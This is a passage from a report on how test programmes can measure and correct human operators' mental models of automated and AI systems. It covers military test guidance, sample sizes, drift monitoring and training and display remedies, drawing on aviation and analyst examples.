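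The ratio is also very sensitive to small differences in people's answers. If the first operator had answered 92% instead of 93%, the ratio would have been 0.37 instead of 0.26. An answer of 100% has infinite log-odds, so testers would have to limit answers to a range such as 1–99%. Testers would be safer starting from moderate beliefs, using many readings, and dividing the total observed change by the total warranted change.

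An average can be misleading when many estimates don't change, as in Biswas and colleagues' data. Testers should look at the individual answers before describing anyone as a slow updater.

This ratio is only an illustration and has not been validated. It has no established cut-off for rigidity, and it is unknown whether a low ratio predicts poor performance on the job. Asking operators for confidence ratings may also prompt them to reconsider a diagnosis they would otherwise have kept.

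### Looking, understanding and acting

Testers could avoid interrupting operators by recording where they look and what they do. Eye tracking can show whether a pilot looked at a mode annunciation after it changed. But Mumaw and Billman warn that people can look at a display while thinking about something else, such as a radio message. They may also fail to see something unexpected right where they are looking. In one experiment, almost half the people following the action in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla costume walk through it.

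Pilots can also notice some changes without looking directly at them, such as an airspeed scale moving quickly at the edge of their vision. The absence of a glance is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that a pilot missed a change.

Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the gold standard for showing that a pilot noticed and understood a change. Even then, they would check understanding separately, since a pilot may follow a procedure without knowing the reason for it. A wrong action, or none, is harder to interpret. Of the 747 pilots who failed to correct the mode that would stop their descent, nine had looked at its label. To find out what went wrong, testers would need to combine several measures, as in this simplified scheme:

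| What went wrong | Looked at the label | Could name the mode | Knew what the mode would do | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not look | no | no | yes | no |
| Looked but did not take it in | yes | no | yes | no |
| Misunderstood the mode | yes | yes | no | no |
| Understood but did not act | yes | yes | yes | no |

Only the pilot who misunderstood the mode has a clearly faulty mental model of it. The pilot who understood it but did not act may have been busy or left the job to the other pilot.

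To find out whether pilots can name the mode, testers can briefly hide the display and ask which mode it showed. Bowers and colleagues similarly paused each four-minute game three times to ask players where the two aircraft were and how much damage they had taken. Asking after the exercise is less disruptive, but by then pilots may have forgotten what they knew.

Mumaw and Billman also mention asking pilots to call out any reading that differs from what they expected. This could reveal a good deal about pilots' mental models because, as they report from interviews, pilots usually have a strong expectation of what they will see before they look. When the wrong mode appears, a pilot who expected the correct one and calls out the difference has a model that is working well, while a pilot who sees the wrong mode and finds nothing odd probably does not understand what it does.

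### General tests of flexibility

The best-known candidate for a short standard test to identify inflexible operators is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. People sort cards by colour, number or shape, and have to work out the rule from being told whether each choice is right. The rule changes without warning, and errors made by continuing to follow the old one are called perseverative errors.

*A systematic narrative review of the involvement of executive functions* (Enriquez-Geppert, Smit and colleagues, 2024) covers 12 studies of 856 pilots and reports mixed results for tests of this kind. Two of the studies tested whether pilots would continue a landing when the crosswind was too strong, a decision that seems to call for flexibility. Among 24 private pilots, perseverative errors on the card test did not significantly predict who would continue. Among 32 others, half of whom continued, those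 who did not had made fewer errors on the card test. In both studies, a working memory test more clearly distinguished the pilots who continued from those who did not.

The card test may be too easy for pilots. Psychologists developed it to detect damage to the frontal lobes, and Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues warn that healthy people may make so few perseverative errors that their scores barely differ. None of the 12 studies examined how pilots interact with automation, so they give no direct evidence on whether the test predicts rigid beliefs about an automated system. It may not, because people who sort cards have no long-held belief to give up and find out after every card whether they were right, whereas an operator may work for months without learning of a mistake.

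Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues suggest building tests of flexibility into flight simulators. Pilots might have to switch from monitoring instruments to answering an alert, and researchers would compare their speed with their speed in trials where the task stayed the same. This is closer to a pilot's work than a card-sorting test, but it measures only how quickly people switch tasks. A pilot could turn to the alert at once and still misread it because of an outdated belief about the autopilot. Changing the autopilot's behaviour without warning would test that belief directly.

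## How a test programme can follow operators' mental models over time

An operator who predicts a system's behaviour well when it enters service may predict it badly three years later, either because the system has changed or because the operator has forgotten conditions that rarely mattered. A programme cannot detect either problem if it tests operators only once, before the system enters service. It also has to test them later and compare operators who have different amounts of experience with the system.

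### Why one early test is not enough

Nobody has years of experience with a system that has not yet entered service. Suppose an analyst uses a new classifier to label 300 clips a day, and the classifier behaves unusually on one clip in 2,000. In a two-week trial, the analyst will see this behaviour only once or twice in about 3,000 clips. After 200 working days in service, they will have seen it about 30 times in 60,000 clips. By then the analyst might have learned about the exception or come to believe that it can be ignored, and the trial cannot show which.

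Test participants may also differ from the eventual users. A "golden crew", a hand-picked team of unusually capable people who may have worked closely with the developers, can make a system look easier to understand than ordinary newcomers will find it. Such a crew is also a poor substitute for long-serving operators, because its members have learned about the system partly by looking for its faults, while long-serving operators have learned mostly from days when nothing went wrong.

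Testers have often paid little attention to operators of any kind. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has focused on the technology's performance and reliability, and not on how integrating it with operators may affect performance.

### What the Defense Department asks of testers

Under CDAO's guidance, a test strategy should evaluate operators' mental models, use representative operators, let them use the system freely, and re-evaluate their models after the system enters service. The test strategy is the plan for what testers will measure, when, and with what resources. Free use matters because a script can hide a mistaken belief. If the script requires an analyst to check every night label, testers won't find out that the analyst would normally have trusted those labels.

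The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises this advice for the government teams that test systems during development. It tells them to assess what operators believe about a system and how well those beliefs predict its behaviour, and to assess training with representative users rather than engineers, contractors or golden crews. It presents free use mainly as a way to find emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected behaviour that arises when people and systems interact.

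The guidebook is vaguer about what should happen after a system enters service. It suggests that the test strategy "should consider" evaluating both the system and its operators, because operators often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over tasks. It does not give outdated beliefs as a reason. It also recommends continuous monitoring for performance drift, but defines drift as a gap between the system's performance in the field and in tests. Monitoring overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem with the earlier classifier update, which raised accuracy but doubled the errors that got past the analyst.

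The department concedes in the guidebook that testers still lack a complete set of measures for how well people and AI systems work together. It also warns that testers need to know whether the team reached its decisions for valid reasons, as well as whether the outcomes were good. For example, an analyst who accepts a correct label because they wrongly believe the classifier never fails on trucks would still get full marks on a test that counts only correct decisions.

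The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December, is binding, unlike CDAO's guidance and the guidebook. In effect, it requires operational test agencies, the military organisations that test systems under realistic conditions, to test operators' mental models. The agencies must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system is operating outside its expected limits, and whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

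The manual requires each programme to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the system enters service, and to monitor for changes to the system's design or environment that may call for them. It does not list changes in the operators, so a programme could comply without ever retesting operators who had gradually forgotten a condition while the software and its surroundings stayed the same. The manual also excludes generative AI, so it does not cover chatbots.

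### Whether the guidance still applies and who does the testing

Both pieces of advice appear to be current in late 2026. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page still linked to the guidance in July, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed the guidebook in June with no replacement. A companion guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026), covers systems that need little or no operator involvement. These sources don't show how many programmes follow the advice.

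Contractors and government teams test a system during development, and an operational test agency then tests it with military users. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing of the programmes on its oversight list. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance on testing AI.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined CDAO's role in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, CDAO still has principal responsibility for AI across the department. But since August 2025 it has been under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office also published the guidebook. CDAO's Responsible AI Division had the task of building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles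 to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. That month the department counted 378 uses of AI.

The operational test office has also shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to have undocumented shortcomings when they reached users.

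These cuts make long-term studies of operators less likely, since such studies need staff for years after a system enters service. Even monitoring of the AI itself is uncertain. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. A GAO report has also recommended that the department's test policies require repeated rounds of testing and ongoing user input. The department fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

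### Crossing experience with system version

The most informative comparison after an update includes both operators who are new to the system and operators who have used the old version for years. Testers randomly assign half of each group to the old version and half to the new one, and give each operator the training and update notices that real users of their assigned version would get. All the operators then see the same cases and predict what their version will do.

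In this invented example, the table shows the share of cases they predict correctly:

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operators | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| Experienced operators | 92% | 70% | −22 points |

The new version is somewhat harder to predict even for new operators, who have no old habits and score 5 points lower on it than on the old one. Experienced operators score 22 points lower, an extra loss of 17 points. Without the new operators, testers might have attributed all 22 points to outdated knowledge. If they had tested only the new version, they would have seen a 5-point gap between the two groups and missed how far the experienced operators' scores had fallen.

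Experienced operators led new operators by 12 points on the old version and trail them by 5 points after the update, a total change of 17 points. If their knowledge specific to the old version had simply become useless, that would explain the loss of the 12-point lead. The 5-point deficit suggests that their old knowledge is misleading them.

Percentages can exaggerate or hide such differences, because someone who already scores 92% has much more room to fall than to improve. In this example, however, the experienced operators were ahead on the old version and behind on the new one, and this reversal would appear on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

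Other explanations are possible, because testers can randomly assign people to a version but not to a level of experience. The new operators may have just finished a course that covered the new version, while the experienced ones got a one-page notice. The experienced operators may also be older, work different shifts, or have joined when the unit had different entry standards. Any of these could affect how well people cope with an update. Testers can reduce the problem by giving both groups the same briefing and comparing people with similar backgrounds.

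Adding a third group, analysts who have studied video for ten years but have never used this classifier, would help to separate experience with the system from experience in the domain. If they score 80% on the old version and 75% on the new one, like the new operators, then experience with the old classifier more likely caused the extra loss. If they also drop by 22 points, the cause is more likely something common to experienced analysts, such as a habit of judging a clip by how hard it looks to a person.

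A single round of tests cannot show whether the experienced operators are rigid or just have out-of-date knowledge. Testers could find out by giving every operator on the new version the same two weeks of practice with feedback, then testing them again. If the experienced group rises from 70% to 90%, its knowledge was out of date but easy to correct. If it reaches only 72% while the new operators reach 85%, there is a much stronger case that the experienced operators are holding on to old beliefs despite the feedback.

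Testers need to plan this comparison before the update. Once everyone has moved to the new version, operators start to forget the old one, and soon nobody can provide a fair score for it. The testers also need a working copy of the old version. Many programmes should have one, because the manual requires test organisations to support returning a system to an earlier version if problems occur.

### How many operators a test needs

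Suppose testers change a system without warning and expect 90% of new operators and 60% of experienced ones to notice within a set number of cases. A standard formula gives the number of operators needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.6)² ≈ 32

Here 0.75 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when the groups do not really differ. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is as large as expected. A stricter calculation for small groups gives about 38.

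Smaller differences need far more people:

| New operators who notice | Experienced operators who notice | Operators needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 32 |
| 90% | 75% | 100 |
| 90% | 80% | 199 |

Few programmes can find 100 experts on one system. The eye-tracking study of Boeing 747 pilots had only 20, although the aircraft was widely used. With 12 operators in each group, a test has only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 90% and 60%. Because a test that small could easily miss a large difference, testers should report the range of differences consistent with their results, not just whether the result was significant.

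The comparison of two groups on two versions has the same problem. Suppose the scores in each of its four cells have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 32 operators in each cell, or 128 in all, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 24 for experienced operators' extra loss of 17 points, and from about 0 to 10 for the 5-point gap between the groups on the new version. With 12 in each cell, the intervals are 6 to 28 and −3 to 13. A small programme could therefore show that experienced operators lose more from an update, but not whether their old knowledge makes them worse than newcomers.

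When experienced operators are scarce, testers can compensate by recruiting more newcomers, but only up to a point. If scores vary equally within both groups, 20 experienced operators and 80 newcomers give as precise a comparison as 32 of each. With only 16 experienced operators, no number of newcomers would give that precision.

Testers can also ask each operator to predict more cases. Suppose operators' true abilities have a standard deviation of 6 points and their average score is 80%. With 20 cases each, chance raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 11 points. With 80 cases it is about 7.5, so the testers need only about half as many operators for the same precision. Beyond that, extra cases help less and less because they cannot reduce the real differences between people, and they also tire the operators.

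### Testing the same people again

Following the same operators over several years avoids some problems of comparing different people, since each operator's earlier score serves as a baseline. But taking the test can change what operators know. An operator who misses a question about a rare condition may look it up afterwards and then understand the system better than colleagues who never took the test.

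New cases in each round prevent operators from relying on remembered answers, but operators can still learn what kinds of question to expect. Testers can measure this effect by adding first-time participants with equal operating experience to each round. Suppose operators who took the test a year ago score 85% and first-time participants score 78%. If the two groups are otherwise alike, taking the earlier test added about 7 points, and 78% is the better estimate of how the rest of the workforce would score.

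Operators also leave between rounds, which can change a unit's average score even if nobody learns anything. Suppose 40 operators average 80% in the first round, and ten of them, who averaged 68%, leave before the second. The other 30 averaged 84%, so the unit's average will rise by 4 points if their scores stay the same. The average can fall if the best operators leave for promotion. Testers should compare each remaining operator's score with their earlier one. They should also try to test people shortly before they leave. Otherwise the "experienced" group will consist only of those who stayed, who may have been better or more cautious from the start.

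Operators also expect trouble when they know they are taking a test. A pilot in a simulator for an annual check will watch for failures that they might miss on a quiet flight. Even test sessions without failures do not recreate the boredom of the two-hundredth routine shift.

Airport security offers a way round this. Software at some checkpoints occasionally adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then reveals it after the screener responds or misses it. A video unit could insert a few recorded clips into analysts' normal work and ask them to predict the classifier's label. Analysts would know that such clips exist but not when to expect them. The unit would have to be very careful doing this during live operations, where somebody might act on a fictional threat or dismiss a real one as a test.

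### Watching for drift in daily work

Tests every six or twelve months can miss a change that happens between them. Daily records can reveal such changes, so a programme might track how often operators override the system, check its output by hand or switch it off. A sudden jump in any of these is easy to spot, but drift usually shows up as a small change that persists.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control, can detect such changes. Suppose analysts normally override 10 of every 100 labels, and testers want to know if the rate rises to 14. They choose a reference value halfway between the two, 12, and update a running total each week:

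new total = old total + this week's overrides − 12, or 0 if the result is negative

Weeks with fewer than 12 overrides pull the total down towards zero and weeks with more push it up. The chart gives an alarm when the total passes a limit, here 8:

| Week | Overrides per 100 labels | Difference from 12 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 13 | +1 | 3 |
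| 5 | 15 | +3 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 15 | +3 | 9 (alarm) |

No single week's count looks alarming. If the analysts handle 100 labels a week, chance alone gives the weekly count of overrides a standard deviation of 3, so a chart that flagged only weeks more than three standard deviations above normal would flag only counts above 19. The cumulative chart detects smaller rises because it adds up the excesses from week to week. With these settings, it would take about five weeks on average to detect a rise to 14, and would give a false alarm once every few years. A lower limit would detect the rise sooner but give more false alarms. The programme should run a second chart for falls in the override rate, since operators who stop overriding may have stopped checking.

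The alarm shows only that the override rate has probably changed. The classifier may be making 14 errors per 100 labels instead of 10, with analysts catching them all. Or it may still be making 10 errors, with analysts rejecting those and four correct labels. The chart looks the same in both cases, although the analysts are doing their job well in the first and their mental model may have become worse in the second. The rate may also have changed because the unit started to receive more night footage or because a new shift has different habits.

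The override rate can also stay flat when the classifier makes more errors and the analysts catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the analysts at first catch all 10 errors in every 100 labels. If the errors then double to 20 and the analysts catch only half, they still override 10 labels per 100, but they now miss ten errors a week.

To find the cause, testers need separate evidence about the system and its operators. They can run a fixed set of cases through the system every week to see whether its output has changed, and regularly ask a few operators to predict its output on those cases. The operators must not see the results, or they will learn the answers.

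| System's output on the fixed cases | Operators' predictions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed to match | The system changed and operators kept up |
| Changed | Unchanged | The system changed and operators did not notice |
| Unchanged | Changed | Operators' beliefs changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Something else changed, such as the mix of cases or the workload |

The second row shows mental-model drift caused by the system. The third shows drift caused by the operators if their predictions have become less accurate, or ordinary learning if those predictions have become more accurate. The fixed cases won't reveal changes that affect only new kinds of input, so testers also need to check a random sample of recent labels against the truth. The sample should include labels that operators accepted, because any errors that nobody caught will be among them.

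### What civil regulators require

Aviation comes closest to testing operators throughout their careers. Under the traditional US rules, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months, with another check or a simulator course in between. Since 2013, US design rules for airliners have also required the behaviour of cockpit equipment to be "predictable and unambiguous" to the crew. But the regular checks concentrate on manoeuvres and procedures, and a pilot can pass them without predicting what the autopilot will do in an unusual case.

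Aviation regulators also decide what training pilots need when they move to a new version of an aircraft they already fly. To do this well, regulators must judge correctly which differences matter. The US Federal Aviation Administration originally let experienced 737 pilots move to the 737 MAX after a short computer-based course that did not mention the MCAS flight-control software. After MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, the agency began requiring simulator training in November 2020 before pilots could fly the aircraft again.

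Under the rules for medical devices, most user testing happens before sale. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that manufacturers test at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If one user in ten misunderstands a device in some way, a group of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one such user. A group that size is reasonable for discovering problems, but too small for comparing new and experienced users. After sale, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, including through user error. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also requires them to collect data throughout a device's life and use it to look for ways to improve usability. These reports might reveal a doctor's outdated belief, but probably only after it had caused trouble.

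The EU's AI Act addresses operators' understanding more directly. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limits and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers must also monitor how their systems perform after sale. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

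None of these rules specifically requires anyone to check, after each update, whether experienced operators can still predict what the system will do.

### Published results

No test programme appears to have published repeated measurements of operators' mental models of an AI system as it was updated in service. Among the closest work, Carney, Gaspar and Horrey's study of new car owners did not look at the effect of an update, and the five years of radiology records do not show what radiologists expected the AI to do. Military programmes may have results that they cannot release. Until somebody publishes such data, nobody outside those programmes can say whether the extra loss for experienced operators is typically 17 points, 2 points or nothing.

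## What training and design can do to keep models open to correction

Once tests reveal a gap in operators' mental models, a programme can train the operators, help them as they make judgements, or change the system. Researchers have tried all three, but rarely on people with years of experience with the system.

### Letting pilots find the fault themselves

Mumaw thought that pilots learn procedures without a framework for reasoning about the automation. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024) tested a way to teach such a framework. They trained 45 Dutch general aviation pilots on a simulated autopilot. The pilots were qualified to fly on instruments and averaged just under 1,000 flight hours.

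The training taught pilots that each autopilot mode depends on particular sensors, so a pilot who knows what has failed can work out which modes still function. For example, if the tube that measures airspeed is blocked, the indicated speed rises falsely as the aircraft climbs. A mode that climbs at a chosen airspeed will keep raising the nose in response, but one that climbs at a chosen rate still works because it does not use the airspeed reading.

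All the pilots had the same introductory lesson and two hours of training, and flew each failure twice. The three groups of 15 differed only in the first attempt:

- The control group heard beforehand what would fail and how to respond.
- The unguided group had to work it out alone.
- The guided group also had to work it out, but got two hints, such as a question about how to find the current heading.

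Everyone got the full explanation before the second attempt. The pilots then flew six test scenarios, four with new failures and two with failures they had practised. After each scenario, they said what they thought had failed.

| | Guided | Unguided | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures diagnosed correctly | 74.3% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| Scenarios solved in time (median, out of 6) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge test (median, out of 10) | 7 | 6 | 7 |

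The guided group was clearly better at diagnosis, while exploring without hints gave no significant benefit. Both exploratory groups took about two minutes on average to select the most capable modes that still worked, compared with two and a half for the control group, but only the unguided group's advantage was statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how many scenarios they solved or in their knowledge test scores. The guided pilots apparently knew no more about the autopilot than the others, but were better at using what they knew to find a fault.

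Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested the pilots straight after training, so the benefit may not last. Two hours of training was too short for many of them, and some confused the modes before anything had failed. Most importantly for experts, the researchers excluded type-rated pilots, who are qualified on a particular aircraft type, because they already had a lot of experience with automation. The experiment shows that guided exploration can help people build a model of an autopilot, but it didn't test whether exploration makes a model they have relied on for years easier to correct.

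In *Effects of performance pressure on learning during recurrent pilot training* (Sepulcri, van Paassen and colleagues, 2025), seventeen type-rated pilots explored a light-aircraft autopilot that they had never operated. The researchers put some under pressure, for example by telling them that their performance would determine how much training they had to do. The pressure made no significant difference to how often they tried other modes or how they coped with failures in the test. But the groups were small and everyone explored, so the study cannot show whether exploration works better than instruction for such pilots. The pilots also had no old beliefs about this autopilot to give up.

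### Asking people to consider the opposite

A simple remedy for biased use of evidence is to ask people why they might be wrong. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies with opposite conclusions. Asking the students whether they would have judged each study the same way if its result had been reversed reduced their bias, but telling them to be fair and unbiased did not.

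Asking people to argue against a judgment can work on professionals. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked 60 German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after hearing either a high or a low price for it. Those who first had to give reasons against the suggested price were much less influenced by it. However, the price came from a stranger, which makes it easier to give up than one's own diagnosis.

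Results in medical diagnosis are less encouraging. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* found no benefit from making students generate alternative diagnoses. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* found only limited evidence that considering alternatives improves clinical reasoning.

Showing people alternative explanations may help more if it happens early. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* argues that showing physicians alternatives early could keep them from becoming too certain of the first diagnosis that comes to mind. In a 2015 trial with 297 British family doctors, Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues found that doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses before questioning a simulated patient were somewhat more accurate than doctors without a list. Showing the list after doctors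 had reached a diagnosis did not clearly help. For the refinery operator with the falling tank level, the system could show "blocked pipe" beside "pump failure" when the alarm sounds, before the operator has settled on the pump.

Programmes can also teach people about bias in general. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 290 graduate students had one training session either before or after an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Those trained before the case were 19% less likely to choose the inferior answer that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

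In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested about 40 minutes of training on 56 analysts who assess dangers such as floods and pandemics for a European government, and on 116 master's students. Participants answered questionnaires before and after the training. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students from the start, even on questions outside their field, and both groups improved by a similar amount. But the study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from having answered similar questions an hour earlier. The questionnaires also counted looking for confirming evidence as an error, which it often is not, so a better score would not necessarily mean someone was better at diagnosis.

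### A second person

The nuclear power plant crews Woods studied never caught their own mistaken diagnoses, but people who came in with a fresh view did. This suggests that bringing in a second person could help, though their presence alone may not be enough.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students did flight-like tasks on a computer, alone or in pairs. An automated aid prompted them to act, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The students knew the aid could be wrong and their gauges were always accurate, yet they followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs made as many errors as people working alone, even though the second person's job included watching for events.

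Skitka also compared three kinds of training. Students who learned that they could check the aid against the gauges followed 3.84 wrong instructions on average, and those who learned that they must check it followed 3.31, but the difference was not significant. Those who also learned about the errors people tend to make with automation followed 2.59, significantly fewer than the other two groups. However, they missed as many of the events that the aid failed to report as the other groups did.

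Reminders do not reliably protect professionals either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people in general. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing signs they had expected that were not there, so operators' own accounts are a poor way to find out whether they checked.

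Another option is to assign someone to argue against a diagnosis. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested that role in 2002 with 201 employees and managers working in groups of three on a business decision. Groups whose members actually disagreed were less inclined to seek only supporting information. Assigning a devil's advocate in a group that agreed helped less. A supervisor may therefore do better to ask for a second diagnosis from a colleague who hasn't heard the first than to order someone to object.

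### Displays that put contrary evidence in view

A display can remind operators to look for contrary evidence or show it to them directly. Skitka tested a reminder by adding "Verify" to every instruction the aid gave half the participants, but it made no difference.

Showing operators an automated aid's current confidence level has had more success. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested 30 instructor pilots on simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence level at each moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. This is some of the best evidence for a remedy, because the pilots were experienced and the study measured whether they changed their response. However, the aid was new to them,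 and the display would help less if the aid reported high confidence when it was wrong.

Comparing a hypothesis with the evidence point by point has only weak research support. In Yoon and Hammer's experiment, people who saw where their hypothesis conflicted with the plant's behaviour did not make the large gains that some other kinds of help produced. Intelligence agencies use a similar method called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts list explanations and evidence in a table and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. In 2018, David Mandel and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 50 intelligence analysts. Those trained in the method were no more accurate than the others, and their probability estimates were less consistent. Most of the untrained analysts also drew up a similar table, so the trial is stronger evidence against the method's scoring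 rule than against laying out the evidence in a table.

### Notices, retraining and familiar behaviour

When a system changes, a programme can tell operators about the change, retrain them, or keep the system's old behaviour where operators depend on it. There is little controlled evidence on these remedies, and little of it comes from studies of experts.

A notice can reach operators without changing what they do. Before the Kegworth crash, the airline had sent its 737 pilots Boeing's procedure for using the vibration gauges, but the commander still rarely looked at them. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, pilots received instructions on what to do if the aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down. The crew in the second crash, in March 2019, followed some of these instructions. They cut power to the electric stabiliser trim, but could not move the stabiliser by hand and seem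 to have turned the power back on. These accidents don't show how often notices fail, because nobody investigates the flights on which a notice worked.

The content of an update notice can matter as much as whether operators get one. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, participants were much better at recognising a harmful update when they saw the case where the two versions differed most. A notice about the updated video classifier should therefore show daytime clips that the old version labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A notice that reported only the rise in overall accuracy would reassure analysts when they need to start checking the classifier's daytime labels.

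Regulators can also test retraining before requiring it. In September 2020, authorities from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union had airline crews with different levels of experience try the proposed 737 MAX training in a simulator. Van Leeuwen and colleagues' results suggest one possible format for retraining, in which operators face a case where their old rule fails and get hints until they work out why. Nobody appears to have tested this format on long-serving operators after an update.

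If an update keeps a system's old behaviour, users have nothing to unlearn. Developers can encourage this by training the new version with a penalty for errors that the old version didn't make, as Bansal and colleagues did. But familiar behaviour can also hide changes. Boeing added MCAS to make the 737 MAX handle more like earlier 737s, and this similarity helped to justify the short training course. When a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, the aircraft behaved in a way that pilots' experience on earlier versions had not prepared them for. Designers who keep the old behaviour in normal use also need to check whether the system still fails in the old ways.

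### What the remedies cost

Every extra display takes attention from the others. In the earlier SEEV example, the mode annunciation got 36% of the pilot's attention. If designers add a third display that scores 4, just below the annunciation's 4.5, that share falls to 27%. Adding a display to reveal one kind of mistake could therefore make another kind more likely.

Challenges can also weaken correct beliefs. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* notes that considering the opposite may work by making people less certain, so that they move towards a middle answer. An operator who is rightly 95% sure of a diagnosis and moves halfway towards 50% ends up about 73% sure, and may wait too long to act.

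*Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* hints at such a trade-off. Twenty-five medical students examined a simulated patient, sometimes after seeing a wrong diagnosis suggested. Only some had instructions on how to reason. The table shows the average probability they gave to the correct diagnosis.

| | Wrong diagnosis suggested | No wrong diagnosis suggested |
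|---|---|---|
| No reasoning instructions | 56.1% | 78.9% |
| Reasoning instructions | 63.0% | 74.0% |

The instructions had no significant effect overall. With them, performance was 6.9 points higher when there was a wrong suggestion and 4.9 points lower when there was not, but both differences are smaller than the standard errors of about 8 points. If the differences were accurate, the instructions would be worthwhile only when more than about 42% of cases came with a wrong suggestion.

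Programmes can limit these drawbacks by challenging operators only where errors are likely. Suppose an analyst makes 1,000 judgements, 50 of them wrong. Each challenge takes 20 seconds, and challenges correct half of the wrong judgements they are applied to but overturn 4% of the right ones.

| | All 1,000 judgements challenged | 100 doubtful judgements challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements among them | 50 | 30 |
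| Corrected | 25 | 15 |
| Right judgements overturned | 38 | 3 |
| Net change in right judgements | −13 | +12 |
| Time taken | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |

Challenging everything does more harm than good here because most of the analyst's judgements were already right. Selective challenges require a good way to identify doubtful cases, such as a low score from the classifier. They will miss errors when the analyst is confident and the classifier also gives a high score.

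### Retraining people or changing the system

Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that training should not be used to compensate for bad design, but also that it is a relatively quick and cheap remedy. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, likewise tells programmes to remove a hazard through design if they can, and to rely on procedures and training only when better options are not enough. A tester can use the pattern of errors to judge which remedy to try first:

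| What the tests show | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| New and experienced operators make the same wrong prediction | Change the system's behaviour |
| Only experienced operators are wrong, and feedback corrects them | Retrain them on the cases that changed |
| Only experienced operators are wrong, and feedback does not correct them | Restore the old behaviour or make the new behaviour look different |
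| Operators predict correctly when asked but miss the event at work | Change the display |
| Training works but its effect fades before the next course | Change the system, or train more often |

The aborted take-off on the Boeing 737 fits the first row, because both experienced pilots and trainees tended to forget to disconnect the autothrottle. Designers could consider making the autothrottle disengage at any speed when the pilot pulls the levers back. The pilots' simplified rule would then be true, and they would not need to learn the exception below 64 knots. The designers would first need to find out why the exception exists, since removing it could cause a different problem.

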